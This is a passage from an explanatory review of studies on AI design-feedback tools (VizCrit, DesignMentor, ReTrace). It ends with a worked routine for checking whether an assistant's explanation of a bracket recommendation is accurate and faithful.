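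The expert ratings are the strongest evidence that any of these tools improves design work, but they concern early concepts, which the designers had described in a structured form for the experts. A tool that prompts people to elaborate each step may lead to fuller descriptions, which experts may prefer even if the ideas are no better. The study also didn't count how often designers accepted a bad suggestion.

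Feedback can also improve a design when people have little reasoning to inspect. In *VizCrit*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 36 novices to revise a flawed visual design with one of three kinds of feedback. The first was textbook text about principles such as alignment and whitespace. The second marked the design to draw attention to a principle, for example by showing how its elements line up. The third marked specific problems and suggested fixes. Fixed algorithms produced the marks, so the study tests how to display feedback rather than how a language model explains itself.

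Novices who received suggested fixes ended up with fewer design problems than those who received textbook text. They also rated their own work as more creative, but independent experts saw no significant difference. Li and colleagues suspect that following the suggestions gave participants a false sense of creativity, because they trusted the tool and felt they were making progress. The researchers had expected suggested fixes to hinder learning, but the groups' scores on knowledge tests did not differ significantly. With about 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference in learning.

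Counting the remaining problems also favors this kind of tool, because someone who applies every suggested fix will remove the problems that the algorithms look for, whether or not they understand why. For a bracket, "add a rib here" may bring the deflection within its limit sooner than "consider how the load reaches the wall", but a designer who receives only the first comment will know less about what else to try if the rib blocks a screw.

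### Tools that changed the conversation or the reading

An assistant can't explain why mass matters for a job it knows nothing about. In *From Answer Givers to Design Mentors*, Ahn, Liao and colleagues (2026) built DesignMentor, a version of ChatGPT that asks about goals and audience before it comments on a chart or other data visualisation. It then restates the problem, offers hints and principles, and proposes a solution only when necessary. Finally, it asks the person to reflect on what they would change.

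Twenty-four people each discussed one of their own visualisations with DesignMentor and with ordinary ChatGPT-4o, for up to ten minutes with each. ChatGPT-4o gave 243 ready-made suggestions, about ten per conversation, while DesignMentor gave 32. Conversations with DesignMentor averaged 6.2 turns, compared with 3.1 for ChatGPT-4o, and people spent more of their turns answering questions about their work.

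On five-point scales, participants rated DesignMentor higher than ChatGPT-4o for clarifying their goals (4.28 against 3.32) and making them aware of their own design decisions (4.16 against 2.92). The two scored about the same for identifying next steps. Participants reported more mental effort with DesignMentor, but the difference was not significant, and those who only wanted an evaluation of their design sometimes preferred ChatGPT-4o's direct answers. The study found a different kind of conversation and more satisfied participants, but it did not measure whether their revised visualisations were better.

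If an assistant that recommends brackets asked the designer how much deflection the job allows, it could avoid recommending one that bends too far. However, its explanation might then just repeat the designer's answer.

Long reasoning traces create a different problem, because few people will read them. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *ReTrace*, cite a small reasoning model that averaged over 15,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on maths questions, which would take roughly three quarters of an hour to read. Their tool has another language model divide a trace into phases, label them and summarise each step. The reader sees these phases as nested boxes or along a timeline and can open the original text of any step.

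In a study with 18 people, both displays helped participants understand the trace more accurately and with less perceived effort than the raw text did. Felder and colleagues do not claim that the trace matches the processing inside the model, so a designer could accurately understand a trace that is unfaithful. The summaries could also introduce errors. The language model that writes them may leave out a doubt about stiffness, for example, and only a reader who opens the original step would notice. The tool also needs the full trace, which commercial assistants often withhold.

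### A checking routine for the brackets

A designer with an ordinary assistant can still check a recommendation by adapting the tests of faithfulness and accuracy. The following routine does this for one decision, but nobody has tested whether designers who follow it make better choices.

Suppose the brief specifies a load of 4 kN and a deflection limit of 0.6 mm. Before asking the assistant, the designer notes that one more kN/mm of stiffness is worth 15 g. The assistant then writes, "I recommend A because it is lighter. It prints in 6 hours and is stiff enough for the load." The designer first splits this answer into claims, including the one the assistant only implies.

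| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| A is lighter than B | CAD files or a scale |
| A prints in 6 hours | The software that prepares the print |
| A is stiff enough | Simulate the stiffness, divide the load by it and compare with the limit |
| Mass led the assistant to recommend A | New requests to the assistant |
| Saving 30 g is worth losing 3 kN/mm | The designer's own note |

**The designer should verify the claims about the design.** If the simulation confirms 8 kN/mm, A passes. This step can reveal a mistyped mass or a wrong print time, but only if the designer consults something other than the original request. Comparing the explanation with the request only shows whether the assistant copied the figures correctly. The step also misses anything the explanation leaves out, as the evaluations of generated interfaces showed, so the designer should also check the brief for requirements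 that the explanation omits.

The designer can **swap the order of the options** by starting a new conversation that lists B first and changes nothing else. If the assistant now recommends B, the cause could be the order or chance. If it recommends A again, order may still matter. In the earlier choice model, the assistant recommended A with probability 0.80 when A came first and 0.55 when it came second, so one request in each order would produce A both times in 44% of cases (0.80 × 0.55). Detecting the difference reliably would take more than 50 requests in each order. The swap also doesn't test for other hidden influences, such as a manufacturer's name.

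**The designer can remove the stated reason and ask again** by deleting both masses from the request and keeping the original order. In the same choice model, the probability of recommending A would fall from 0.80 to 0.40 if the assistant treated the missing masses as equal. This difference is larger, but the designer would still need about two dozen requests with the masses and two dozen without to detect it reliably.

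If the recommendation changes, mass probably influenced it, though perhaps less than the explanation suggests. If it doesn't change, mass may still have mattered, because the assistant can guess a missing figure or find enough support for A in the other figures. In this example, a thorough tester would find that both mass and order affect the recommendation, so the explanation is right about mass but incomplete.

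The designer can't do all of this for every bracket. In the earlier example of a bracket that might need rework, a check was worth about six minutes, enough to verify a few figures and swap the order once. Dozens of repeated requests make sense for a team that will use the same assistant for hundreds of choices, especially if a script can send the requests.

The routine could also make designers reject good advice. An assistant that favours the first option will still be right whenever the better bracket comes first, so a failed swap makes the recommendation weak evidence for A without showing that A is the wrong choice. The designer can then go back to the note. At 15 g per kN/mm, B's extra stiffness justifies up to 45 g of added mass, and B adds only 30 g, so B is the better choice unless the extra hour of printing matters more than the 15 g difference.
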